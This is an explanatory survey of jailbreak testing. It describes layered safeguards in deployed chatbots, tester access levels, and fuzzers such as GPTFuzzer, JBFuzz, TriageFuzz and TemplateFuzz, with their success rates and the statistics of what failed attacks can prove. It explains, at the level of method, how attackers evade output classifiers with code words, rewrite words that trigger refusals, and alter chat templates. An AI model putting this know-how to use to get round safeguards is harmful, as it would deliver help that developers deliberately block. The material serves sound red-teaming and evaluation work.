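# Testing Jailbreak Defences by Fuzzing Alone and by White-Box Analysis

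## What is tested, and what a tester may be allowed to see

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Most of these models are large language models, which write text in reply to prompts and run chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with ransomware or with making a virus more dangerous, and add layers of protection around the model, called safeguards, in case the training fails. Developers test these safeguards by attacking them and inviting others to do the same. Some testers can only send prompts and read the replies, as any customer could. Others can also see scores from safeguard filters, internal documents, or the model's inner workings.

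Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity, without being redesigned for each one. Studies define "most" differently, so a claim of universality means little unless the threshold is given. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed grading cyber jailbreaks on four scales: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could get it. Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or document to make the model act against its user.

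### One request on its way through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks for a program that encrypts a company's files for ransom. Developers arrange their safeguards differently, but the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026 would handle the request in roughly the following sequence.

The defences a tester faces depend first on the account, so two people can type the same words and face different defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes programmes that give vetted security researchers and biologists more room for dual-use work, meaning work that could serve attackers as well as defenders. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI switches the model to a stricter refusal boundary.

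Next, the prompt goes to an input classifier, a program (here usually a smaller AI model) that sorts text into categories. The classifier gives the prompt a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for instance, set its thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway, and it made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

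If the prompt gets through, the model may still refuse. This trained refusal is a tendency encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. No separate program enforces it, which is one reason rewording the prompt can sometimes get round it.

While the model writes its answer, it also computes activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Some monitors read these numbers instead of the text. When OpenAI's activation classifiers find a suspicious pattern, the system pauses output to the user while a second check examines the content, then resumes or stops. OpenAI also runs a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to compare a response with a list of threats and to block the worst. It examines only conversations already flagged by a classifier that uses less compute. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes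 a similar design at Anthropic. A probe that uses little compute screens the activations for all traffic, and a stage that uses more makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags.

An output classifier then reads the reply. If it reads only the reply, a user can evade it by asking the model to write in code words, so that the ransom program's parts appear under innocent names. Anthropic addresses this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it. After the conversation ends, the developer can still review, restrict or ban the account.

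Academic work describes much the same defences but divides them more finely. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts them into six stages, two of which are missing from the sequence above: rewriting the prompt before the model reads it, and revising the answer before the user sees it.

Very little of this system is visible from outside. The notices listed on OpenAI's help pages include one saying that the request needs additional safety checks and another saying that the content cannot be shown. Which notice appears can depend on recent account activity as well as on the request. Anthropic has sent blocked biology questions to a less capable model, so a tester may receive output from a model other than the one under test.

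It matters, then, whether a test targets the bare model or the whole system, because a score for the bare model describes only one layer, while a score for the whole system doesn't show which layer stopped an attack. OpenAI tests both. It runs one set of jailbreak evaluations on Astra without the production safeguards, and it also red-teams the model and its safeguards together, which means attacking them to find weaknesses.

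### Where fuzzing comes from

Software testers were feeding programs large amounts of automatically generated input long before language models existed. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, trace their experiment to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. Rain put stray characters on the line, and these were crashing basic Unix programs that should at worst have printed an error message. Miller set the problem as a project for a graduate class in autumn 1988, and UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* still links to the assignment.

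Miller and colleagues wrote a program called *fuzz*, which produced streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung. Only crashes and hangs counted as failures, so a program that returned nonsense passed. They presented the method as an inexpensive complement to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct, and said it could not replace such proof.

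The term has since broadened. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn, not necessarily at random, from a space that extends beyond what the program expects. It uses the term "bug oracle" for the mechanism that decides whether a run has broken the security policy. The Unix tests used a crash as the oracle, and a crash is easy to recognise. A harmful reply looks like any other text, so a jailbreak tester needs an oracle that can judge what the text means.

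Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers into black-, grey- and white-box by how much each observes of the program as it runs. Godefroid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, illustrates the difference with a program that takes a number *x*, adds 3, and fails if the result is 13. A black-box fuzzer that picks 32-bit numbers at random has one chance in 2³², about 4.3 billion, of hitting the failure on any run. At one run a second, it would need some 136 years on average. A white-box fuzzer starts with any value, say 0, and records the condition that kept the program from failing, *x* + 3 ≠ 13. It then reverses the condition, solves *x* + 3 = 13, and finds the bug on its second run, with *x* = 10. Grey-box fuzzers fall between the two. They collect some information that takes little computation to gather, typically which parts of the code an input reached, and use it to choose what to try next.

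Fuzzing is a way of producing tests, while "black-box" describes what the tester can observe. A fuzzer can be white-box, as Godefroid's example shows, and a person who types one prompt into a chatbot has black-box access but is not fuzzing. Testing a jailbreak defence by fuzzing alone combines the two, since the tester searches for prompts automatically and sees only the replies.

Deployed models can be hard to fuzz. Godefroid notes that cloud services are hard to fuzz because fuzzing needs fast runs and an application that returns to the same state after each one. A service that tightens its rules for flagged accounts does not return to the same state, so the hundredth prompt from one account may face a stricter defence than the first.

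### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model. It uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own.

White-box access here covers the model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output, so an attacker can use them to choose changes that move the output toward what they want. Fine-tuning means training the model further, which can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

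One of the added terms is "de facto" white-box access. Testers with this access can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights, which stay on the developer's servers. They might work through a research interface, or they might write and debug their analysis on a mock copy of the model and give the code to the developer to run on the real one. A commercial service that lets customers fine-tune a model they cannot download already provides part of this access.

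Outside-the-box access concerns how the developer built and deployed the system. It can accompany any of the other levels, but it does not by itself let a tester send prompts.

Casper and colleagues match each level of access to the techniques it permits. Classifier scores, block signals and logs count as grey-box information in a test of safeguards.

| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can do |
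|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies, refusals, block messages | Run fixed sets of prompts; write attacks by hand; search for prompts automatically; try out attacks built on another model |
| Grey-box | The same, plus some internal signals, such as token probabilities, some activations, classifier scores or logs | Also steer a search by those signals; with the right signal, tell which safeguard blocked a prompt |
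| De facto white-box | The results of any analysis the tester submits, but never a copy of the weights | Also use gradients to build attacks; alter activations directly; study the model's internal mechanisms; fine-tune |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Documentation, source code, training data, policies, internal test results | Check methods and data; aim tests at what the developer left untried |

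(A token is a word or piece of a word. Models write by assigning a probability to each possible next token.)

Usage of these labels varies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "blackbox (with logits)" for a setting in which the attacker receives the model's scores for every possible token, which is grey-box by Casper's definitions. Grey-box also covers a wide range of access, so the label is not very informative unless the tester lists the signals. OpenAI gave private testing firms what it calls grey-box access to Astra, which included feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. Its own red-teamers could often also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal safeguard policies, a mixture of grey-box and outside-the-box access.

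Access can also differ between components. A tester might have a model's weights but no access to the classifier that guards it in production. Conversely, Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access prevents auditors from studying input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. A black-box tester cannot tell which layer produced a refusal.

### Success rates, judges and attackers

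Studies usually summarise a jailbreak test by its attack success rate (ASR), but they disagree about the denominator. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed and unlock 40 of the requests, the ASR is 5% per attempt and 40% per request. Both figures are correct. OpenAI reports one of its tests as the defender's success rate, where the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts allowed. This score cannot rise as *n* grows, so it needs to be reported with *n*.

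The number of successes counted in the ASR depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply is a successful jailbreak. The judge should be independent of the defence. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the defended model reviews its own answers before release, and a classifier that is not part of the defence scores the attacks. If one classifier did both jobs, it would count every reply it let through as harmless, and the ASR would be zero whatever the replies contained. Judges also count some failed attacks as successes, and an automated search guided by a judge's scores will find these errors along with real jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason.

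A static attack does not change in response to the target. OpenAI's static tests, for example, use a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote against earlier GPT models. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence under test, but researchers differ over how much adjustment the term requires. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, the adaptive attacker revises its prompt over up to ten attempts. For Nasr and colleagues, an adaptive attacker changes strategy to counter the defence's design and devotes substantial resources to doing so. They exclude generic search algorithms taken from earlier papers and run unaltered. An ordinary fuzzer reacts to replies without using information about the defence's design, so it can be adaptive only in the weaker sense.

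### Three questions a test may answer

Showing that a failure exists is easiest, because one successful prompt is enough, provided that the judge was right and others can reproduce the result. It doesn't matter how the tester found the prompt or what access they had, as long as the prompt works on the system that ordinary users have.

How hard a failure is to find, whether measured in attempts, hours, computing power or expertise, is a separate question. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set it aside, giving the attacker ample computing power and asking only whether a defence can be broken. Developers tend to base their case on difficulty. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built on deep learning, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort to discover them. The discovery of a jailbreak is consistent with that position only if finding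 it took a lot of effort. That effort depends on who was looking and what they had to work with, so measured robustness, the resistance that a test reports, depends partly on the tester. OpenAI says, for example, that its red-teamers' privileged access makes jailbreaks easier to find than they would be from replies alone.

The last question is whether any failures remain. Godefroid asks when one can safely stop fuzzing, and his ideal answer is a proof. A proof is easy for his program with the number 13, because the code has only two paths and a white-box fuzzer can try both. Large programs have far too many paths for that. Language models add another obstacle, because a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and "harmful help" has no exact definition. Queries cannot replace a proof because, as Casper and colleagues put it, no finite number of them can guarantee anything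 about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

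## How jailbreak fuzzers work and what laboratory tests of them show

Fuzzing with prompts alone cannot prove that a model is safe, but it can find jailbreaks with little human effort. Most jailbreak fuzzers follow a design that *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted from AFL, a popular software fuzzer. The models attacked in the paper are long out of date, but researchers still use GPTFuzzer as the baseline for new fuzzers.

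### The fuzzing loop

GPTFuzzer works on templates. A template is a text, usually a scenario or a role for the model to play, with a blank into which any harmful question will fit. The program runs through a cycle:

1. It starts with a pool of templates, known as seeds. Yu and colleagues used 77 that people had written by hand.
2. It picks one seed from the pool.
3. It mutates the seed, which means making an altered copy. Software fuzzers flip bits or overwrite bytes, but that would turn prose into gibberish, so GPTFuzzer has ChatGPT do the rewriting. ChatGPT may invent a new scenario in the same style, merge two templates, add text at the front, shorten the template or rephrase it.
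4. It puts a harmful question in the blank and sends the result to the target model.
5. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. GPTFuzzer's judge is a small language model that the team trained on replies they had labelled by hand. A reply with illicit content counts even if it comes with warnings.
6. If the verdict is yes, the new template joins the pool. If not, the program discards it. The cycle then starts again, until the query budget runs out.

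Later fuzzers vary the details. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025) tries each template on many questions and keeps any template that gets the model to answer at least one. *PAPILLON* (2024) makes several preliminary attempts at each question to make up for a shortage of seeds, and counts those attempts in its query total.

How well the loop works depends heavily on the seed templates. A single handwritten template unlocked 99 of 100 questions on the versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B that Yu and colleagues tested, so fuzzing could add almost nothing. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat was more resistant. The best template unlocked 20 questions, and all 77 together unlocked 54. The team then allowed the fuzzer up to 500 queries for each of the remaining 46. Starting from the five best templates, it unlocked all 46, in about 22 queries each. Starting only from templates that had never worked on Llama 2, it unlocked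 21. The 22 queries don't include the 7,700 (77 templates times 100 questions) already sent to the same model to find the best templates.

### Choosing a seed as a bandit problem

Queries take time and money, so the fuzzer needs a good rule for choosing the next seed. This is like choosing which slot machine, or one-armed bandit, to play when the payouts are unknown, with seeds as the machines and jailbreaks as the payouts. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while playing them all equally wastes money on bad ones.

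A common solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds the fuzzer has run, n is the number of times it has picked this seed, and c is a constant that the tester sets. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few trials.

Suppose the fuzzer has run 20 rounds with three seeds, a jailbreak scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and c is 0.5.

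| Seed | Times picked | Jailbreaks | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The fuzzer picks C, although C has never worked, because one failure is weak evidence against it. If C fails again, its score drops to 0.71 and the fuzzer picks A next. If c were 0.2, the bonuses would be smaller and the fuzzer would have picked A instead of C.

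UCB can still keep choosing one early success and its descendants. Yu and colleagues therefore arranged the seeds in a tree, with each mutant below its parent. Their rule sometimes picks an older template instead of its newest descendant, and it reduces the reward for long lines of descent. They compared the rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a limit of 50,000 queries, counting a question as a success if any of the five best templates worked on it. The tree rule succeeded on 87% of the questions, UCB on 81% and random choice on 55%.

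The choice of seed-selection rule made less difference when Gohil (2025), in *JBFuzz*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-3.5. Random choice jailbroke the model on all 100 questions, but took 624 queries, compared with 435 for a rule that favoured seeds with a good record. Selection probably matters more when the target is harder to jailbreak, since most seeds work on an easy target.

### Three recent fuzzers

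Gohil built JBFuzz for speed. The old handwritten templates have been public for years, and developers have probably trained their models to refuse them, so JBFuzz starts from new ones that a language model wrote on the same themes. It mutates them by swapping words for synonyms, which takes a few thousandths of a second per template. It never adds the mutated templates to the pool, but gives more weight to the original templates that produced successful mutations. To judge each reply, JBFuzz converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small classifier uses that list to label the reply harmful or not.

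The JBFuzz tests covered nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, with 100 harmful questions and at most 1,000 queries per model. JBFuzz got eight of the models to answer every question and Llama 2 to answer 91% of them, using an average of about seven queries per question.

Even the figure of seven overstates the difficulty, because JBFuzz draws a question at random in each round and may draw one it has already succeeded on. On GPT-3.5 it made 380 queries and 89% of them succeeded, which comes to about 340 jailbreaks for 100 questions. On Gemini 2.0, 97% succeeded. When nearly every attempt works, the fuzzer is hardly searching, and its success is due mostly to the new seeds. Gohil also chose not to assess the quality of the replies, so a success means only that the classifier labelled the reply harmful, not that the reply would have helped anyone do harm.

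Gohil considered only one added defence, a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts whose wording a language model assigns a low probability. Gohil checked the successful prompts against a threshold after the attack, rather than running the attack against a live filter, and all of them passed.

Hosted services limit how fast customers can send prompts, and they may suspend accounts that keep attempting jailbreaks. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on attacks limited to 10 to 25 queries per request. Its fuzzer, TriageFuzz, compensates for the small number of queries by analysing a surrogate, a second model whose internals anyone can inspect, in this case Llama 3.1 8B.

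Before the attack, the team trained a simple classifier on the surrogate's activations to score how strongly a prompt tends towards refusal. They also searched for the attention head (a component that controls how much each word influences the others) with the greatest effect on how the surrogate represents refusal. This head's weights indicate which words in a prompt are likely to trigger a refusal, and another language model rewrites those words while leaving the rest largely unchanged. If every rewrite fails, TriageFuzz applies most of the next round's mutations to the failed rewrites with the lowest refusal scores.

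This works because models tend to refuse the same things. When Chen and colleagues ranked prompts by refusal score in different models, the correlations between the rankings were often close to 0.9. Using a Qwen or Mistral model as the surrogate changed the success rates by only a few points.

With 25 queries per request, TriageFuzz succeeded on 88% to 96% of requests against six open models. It reached 94% on GPT-3.5, 84% on GPT-4o and 80.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MD-Judge, a safety classifier that was not part of the defences, determined which attacks succeeded.

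Chen and colleagues also tested the attack against defences, though only on the open models. A perplexity filter lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3.5 percentage points. SmoothLLM, which randomly garbles several copies of a prompt and combines the results, lowered the range of success rates to 68–81%. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, lowered it to 51.5–66%. Llama Guard may have lowered the success rate most because the surrogate provides information about trained refusal but not about a separate classifier.

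*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mutates a different part of the input, the chat template, and leaves the harmful question unchanged. The template is the fixed format that software wraps around a prompt before a chat model reads it. It contains standing instructions, markers that show who is speaking, and a cue for the model to start its answer.

Shen and colleagues ran 100 rounds on each of twelve open models, trying one altered wrapper per round on 520 harmful requests. On average, the best wrapper succeeded on 90.5% of the requests, and at least one of the best five succeeded on 98.2%. The judge, which matches set phrases, agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The five-wrapper score allows five chances per request for a failure to be counted as a success. The models' accuracy on a standard set of multiple-choice questions fell by only about 1%, so they still functioned.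 The team tested no added defences.

| | JBFuzz (Gohil) | TriageFuzz (Chen and colleagues) | TemplateFuzz (Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Nine open and hosted models | Six open, three hosted | Twelve open, five hosted |
| Query budget | 1,000 per model, for 100 questions | 25 per request (up to 100 in some tests) | 100 rounds of 520 requests per open model |
| Judge | Small classifier of meaning | MD-Judge | Phrase matching |
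| Requests unlocked | 91–100% | 80.5–96% | 98.2% on open models with five wrappers |
| Added defences | Perplexity threshold, checked afterwards | Perplexity filter, SmoothLLM, Llama Guard | None |
| Needs beyond prompts and replies | Nothing | Internals of a surrogate model | Control of the chat template |

Chen and colleagues describe TriageFuzz as a black-box attack, which is accurate for the target because it receives only prompts. The attack also needs white-box access to a second model, the surrogate. Anyone can download a suitable surrogate, so the main limit is that the target and the surrogate must refuse similar prompts.

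TemplateFuzz alters a model's wrapper, which anyone running an open model can do but customers of a hosted one generally can't. For five hosted models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Shen and colleagues therefore had to write the altered wrapper into the prompt. The best single wrapper got answers to between 40% and 100% of 100 questions, and the best five got answers to between 80% and 100%. These are the relevant figures for a hosted model. The 98.2% figure applies to an attacker who has the weights and could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

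### No crash and no coverage

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *LLM-Fuzzer* that a later version of their fuzzer lacks the program crashes and code coverage that software fuzzers rely on for guidance.

A crash is an unambiguous sign that a program has failed. Jailbreaks produce no such sign, so a jailbreak fuzzer relies on a judge to classify the model's replies. Yu and colleagues found that even people struggled to classify some of the replies their judge got wrong. When the judge mistakes a harmless reply for a jailbreak, the fuzzer adds the template to its pool and uses it to generate more.

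Code coverage records which parts of a program the tests have run, and one use of it is to guide a software fuzzer. AFL keeps an input that reaches new code even if nothing crashes, so it can work towards a deeply buried bug in small steps. GPTFuzzer keeps only successful jailbreaks. If a defence blocks every attempt, GPTFuzzer's pool never changes, and it keeps mutating the same seeds with no sign of whether it is getting closer. TriageFuzz provides this missing guidance by using refusal scores to rank failed attempts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an attack on safeguard classifiers, uses the classifier's decisions to block as guidance.

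Coverage also shows which code no test has run. Jailbreak fuzzers have no equivalent. A judge that decides whether replies are harmful assesses only the replies it receives, so it cannot show which kinds of prompt nobody has tried. The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. Gohil, for example, lists a "reliable and automated test coverage evaluator" among the conditions that suit fuzzing, and argues that language models meet it because GPT-4 can judge whether a reply is harmful.

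Some researchers have looked for a substitute inside the model. Neuron coverage, first developed for smaller networks, is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated above some threshold. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that have ranked among the k most active in their layer. Both require access to activations, so a tester who has only prompts and replies cannot use them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, examined 13 coverage criteria and ruled out eight as impractical. Six of the eight would require running the model on all its training data, and the other two suit only small networks. The activations for 8,000 prompts took up 5.2 terabytes, so scale is a problem even for modest tests.

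The team tested the remaining five coverage measures on four open models. A good measure should rise when testers add new kinds of prompt and stay nearly flat when they add paraphrases of old ones. Starting from 1,500 ordinary prompts, the team added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreak prompts. In the models' attention layers, neuron coverage rose on average by 3% with the paraphrases and 15% with the jailbreaks, while top-k neuron coverage rose by 7.5% and 17%. These two measures did best overall. A third measure, which counts distinct patterns of top neurons, rose by 33% in both cases because almost every added prompt produced a new pattern.

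Jailbreak prompts raise neuron coverage, but probably not because they defeat a safeguard. The largest rise, 24%, was in Pythia-12B, which had no safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual format of jailbreak prompts may be responsible in such models. The coverage score also depends on a threshold, which the team set by hand at values from 0.1 to 50 for different models.

More fundamentally, neuron coverage is harder to interpret than code coverage. The same neuron can take part in many behaviours, and a jailbreak may depend on a combination of neurons that have each already fired in harmless tests. Testers who reached 90% coverage therefore could not infer what share of the jailbreaks they had found. Zhou and colleagues had more success using the same signals to detect attacks, distinguishing jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones with about 94% accuracy. Detection is useful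 to defenders, but it doesn't measure what the tests have missed.

### How to read the success rates

The three recent fuzzers use different mutations and judges, and all of them broke most of their targets. This is good evidence that trained refusal alone did not protect these models from automated search. The attacks can also carry over to new questions and models. In 2023 Yu and colleagues developed templates on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna together, and tried the best five on 100 new questions. At least one of the five worked for more than 60% of the questions on GPT-4 and more than 90% on Claude 2. The fuzzer had not queried either model while developing the templates.

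The results are much weaker evidence about systems with several layers of safeguards. Only Chen and colleagues tested attacks with added defences switched on, and only on open models of at most nine billion parameters. In those tests, Llama Guard, a single general-purpose classifier, cut the success rate by 28 to 42 percentage points. The hosted targets may have had filters of their own, which the testers could not see. All of those targets are also older than the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026, and a 100% success rate on GPT-4o or Llama 3 may or may not carry over to these newer systems.

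Low success rates need at least as much caution, even apart from the statistical limits on what failed attempts can prove. A fuzzer mostly tries variations on its seeds, and Yu and colleagues concede that their templates often share expressions and structures, which makes new kinds of attack hard to find. The query budget also matters. GPTFuzzer jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 43 of the 46 hardest questions when Yu and colleagues started it from all 77 templates and allowed 500 queries per question. When Shen and colleagues ran it on the same model with other questions and a limit of 100 queries, it succeeded on 15 out of 50.

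Chen and colleagues' test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest warning against relying on a single fuzzer. With the same judge and a budget of 25 queries per request, GPTFuzzer succeeded on 3% of requests and TriageFuzz on 80.5%. A tester who had run only GPTFuzzer could have reported that Claude resisted 97% of the requests, but most of that apparent robustness would have come from the choice of fuzzer.

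## What a finite number of queries can prove

One working jailbreak proves that a defence can fail, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it won't, because the next prompt might work. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about software in 1970, writing that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

A long run of harmless results can be weak evidence that a program has no failures. Godefroid's program fails on one number out of about 4.3 billion, so a tester who tried a billion numbers at random would still have a 79% chance of missing the failure.

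Failed attempts can, however, limit how common jailbreaks are among prompts of the kind that the tester tried.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from a fixed source, such as a program that fills in a set of templates. An unknown share *p* of these prompts would work as jailbreaks. Each draw fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

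If *p* is large, a long run of failures is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which the research organisation FAR.AI has used in its tests of deployed models. After 1,000 random draws with no success, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million draws with no success.

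| Random draws, all failures | Ceiling on *p* | Jailbreaks still possible per million draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The draws must be independent. If 1,000 prompts come from ten templates, and all 100 versions of a template succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten independent draws, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to 26%.

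The rule also assumes that the judge never misses a jailbreak. A judge that catches only half of them doubles the ceiling, and the error can be larger. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a blind human audit of replies from a small open model. Of the replies that two automated judges had both passed as harmless, 3% were harmful. A tester who relied on those judges could record 1,000 failed attacks in a row when about 30 of them had succeeded.

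### Why the ceiling does not cover an attacker

The ceiling applies only to the source the tester sampled. If the source is a random sample of last month's customer traffic, the result is a fair guide to how often similar customers will trigger a failure next month. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from the tester's source, and may use prompts that the source would never produce. A fuzzer that rewrites role-play stories in English will not produce a question in cipher, so no number of draws from it can show whether ciphers work.

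GPTFuzzer succeeded 3% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and TriageFuzz succeeded 80.5% of the time, so the success rate depends heavily on which fuzzer generates the prompts. A confidence interval around the 3% would have been a good estimate of GPTFuzzer's success rate but no guide to TriageFuzz's.

Attackers can also learn during an attack. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker model that keeps training as it attacks with one that only draws many samples. With 120 samples each, the model that kept training succeeded 72.4% of the time on average, and the other 55.9%.

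A jailbreak's rarity gives little protection once someone has found it. A prompt that a random search would hit once in a million draws may work nearly every time for anyone who copies it from a forum. The rule of three bounds only the chance that a random draw finds such a prompt, so it doesn't show how often the prompt works when someone sends it.

Researchers sometimes draw a stronger conclusion from a low discovery rate. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that searches for a model's weaknesses and then repairs them. The discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3% in a second round of red-teaming after the repair, and the paper takes this as proof that the repair was comprehensive and removed the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities. The fall is good evidence that the repaired system resists this kind of search, but much weaker evidence about attackers who search differently, because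 "discoverable" here means discoverable by ARES's method.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

The rule of three uses only the number of failed attempts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to extract more information from a fuzzing run. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest know that they have missed some species, and they estimate how many from the number of species they caught only once. The more species they have caught just once, the more they have probably missed.

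For Böhme, each test input is like an insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about its behaviour. With the software fuzzer AFL, the species is the path that the input takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashes. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new species is

*f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs. Each input here belongs to one species, so *f*₁ is also the number of inputs that revealed something seen only once.

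The first crash would be a new species, so the chance that the next input causes that crash can't be larger than the chance of finding any new species. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that the next input exposes a bug when no earlier input has.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. The first day went as follows.

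| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Continuing the fuzzing run was worthwhile after 12 hours but probably not after 24. AFL's display was little help with this decision. The time since the last new path fell from 18 minutes at the first reading to 31 seconds at the second, which made the fuzzer seem more active when it had nearly finished.

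Because AFL had found no crashes after a day, the rule of three would give a lower ceiling on the crash rate, about 2.4 per 100 million inputs. But it would give the same figure for any program that ran 124.8 million inputs without crashing, even one that was still doing something new on every second input, whereas Good–Turing would give that program a higher ceiling.

The last row of the table also uses *f*₂, the number of paths seen exactly twice. The number of paths still missing is roughly *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, with 447 seen once and 70 seen twice, so the estimate was about 1,427 missing paths and 6,371 in total. After a week it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the earlier estimate was about 18% too high.

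Böhme presents this as an answer to an older argument by Hamlet and Taylor, who held that no amount of fuzzing without a failure justifies any confidence that a program has no bugs. Both can be right, because Good–Turing estimates the chance that the *next input* will expose a bug, and that chance can be tiny even in a program that has one. Böhme also notes that the estimates hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds and mutations, a limitation they share with the rule of three.

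### What adaptive search does to the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. AFL breaks this assumption by design, because it keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them further. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, the fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%, because AFL had reached a new part of the program.

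Böhme originally reported that the estimates still performed well for AFL. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) were less optimistic in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. An adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular bug as it learns, and estimators designed for random inputs substantially understate the risk. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. They proposed new estimators to correct the bias, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe the bias as an obstacle to estimating how much code a fuzzer can reach.

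Good–Turing can also overestimate. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely visited branch about 1,000 steps long. When the hundredth input enters this branch, the number of steps seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that revealed at least one step seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of plain Good–Turing's.

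This problem affects some jailbreak fuzzers more than others. As long as every attempt fails, GPTFuzzer keeps sampling variations of the same seeds at much the same rates, so the rule of three applies reasonably well, but only to those variations. TriageFuzz learns from failed attempts, so the distribution it samples from changes even when no attempt succeeds.

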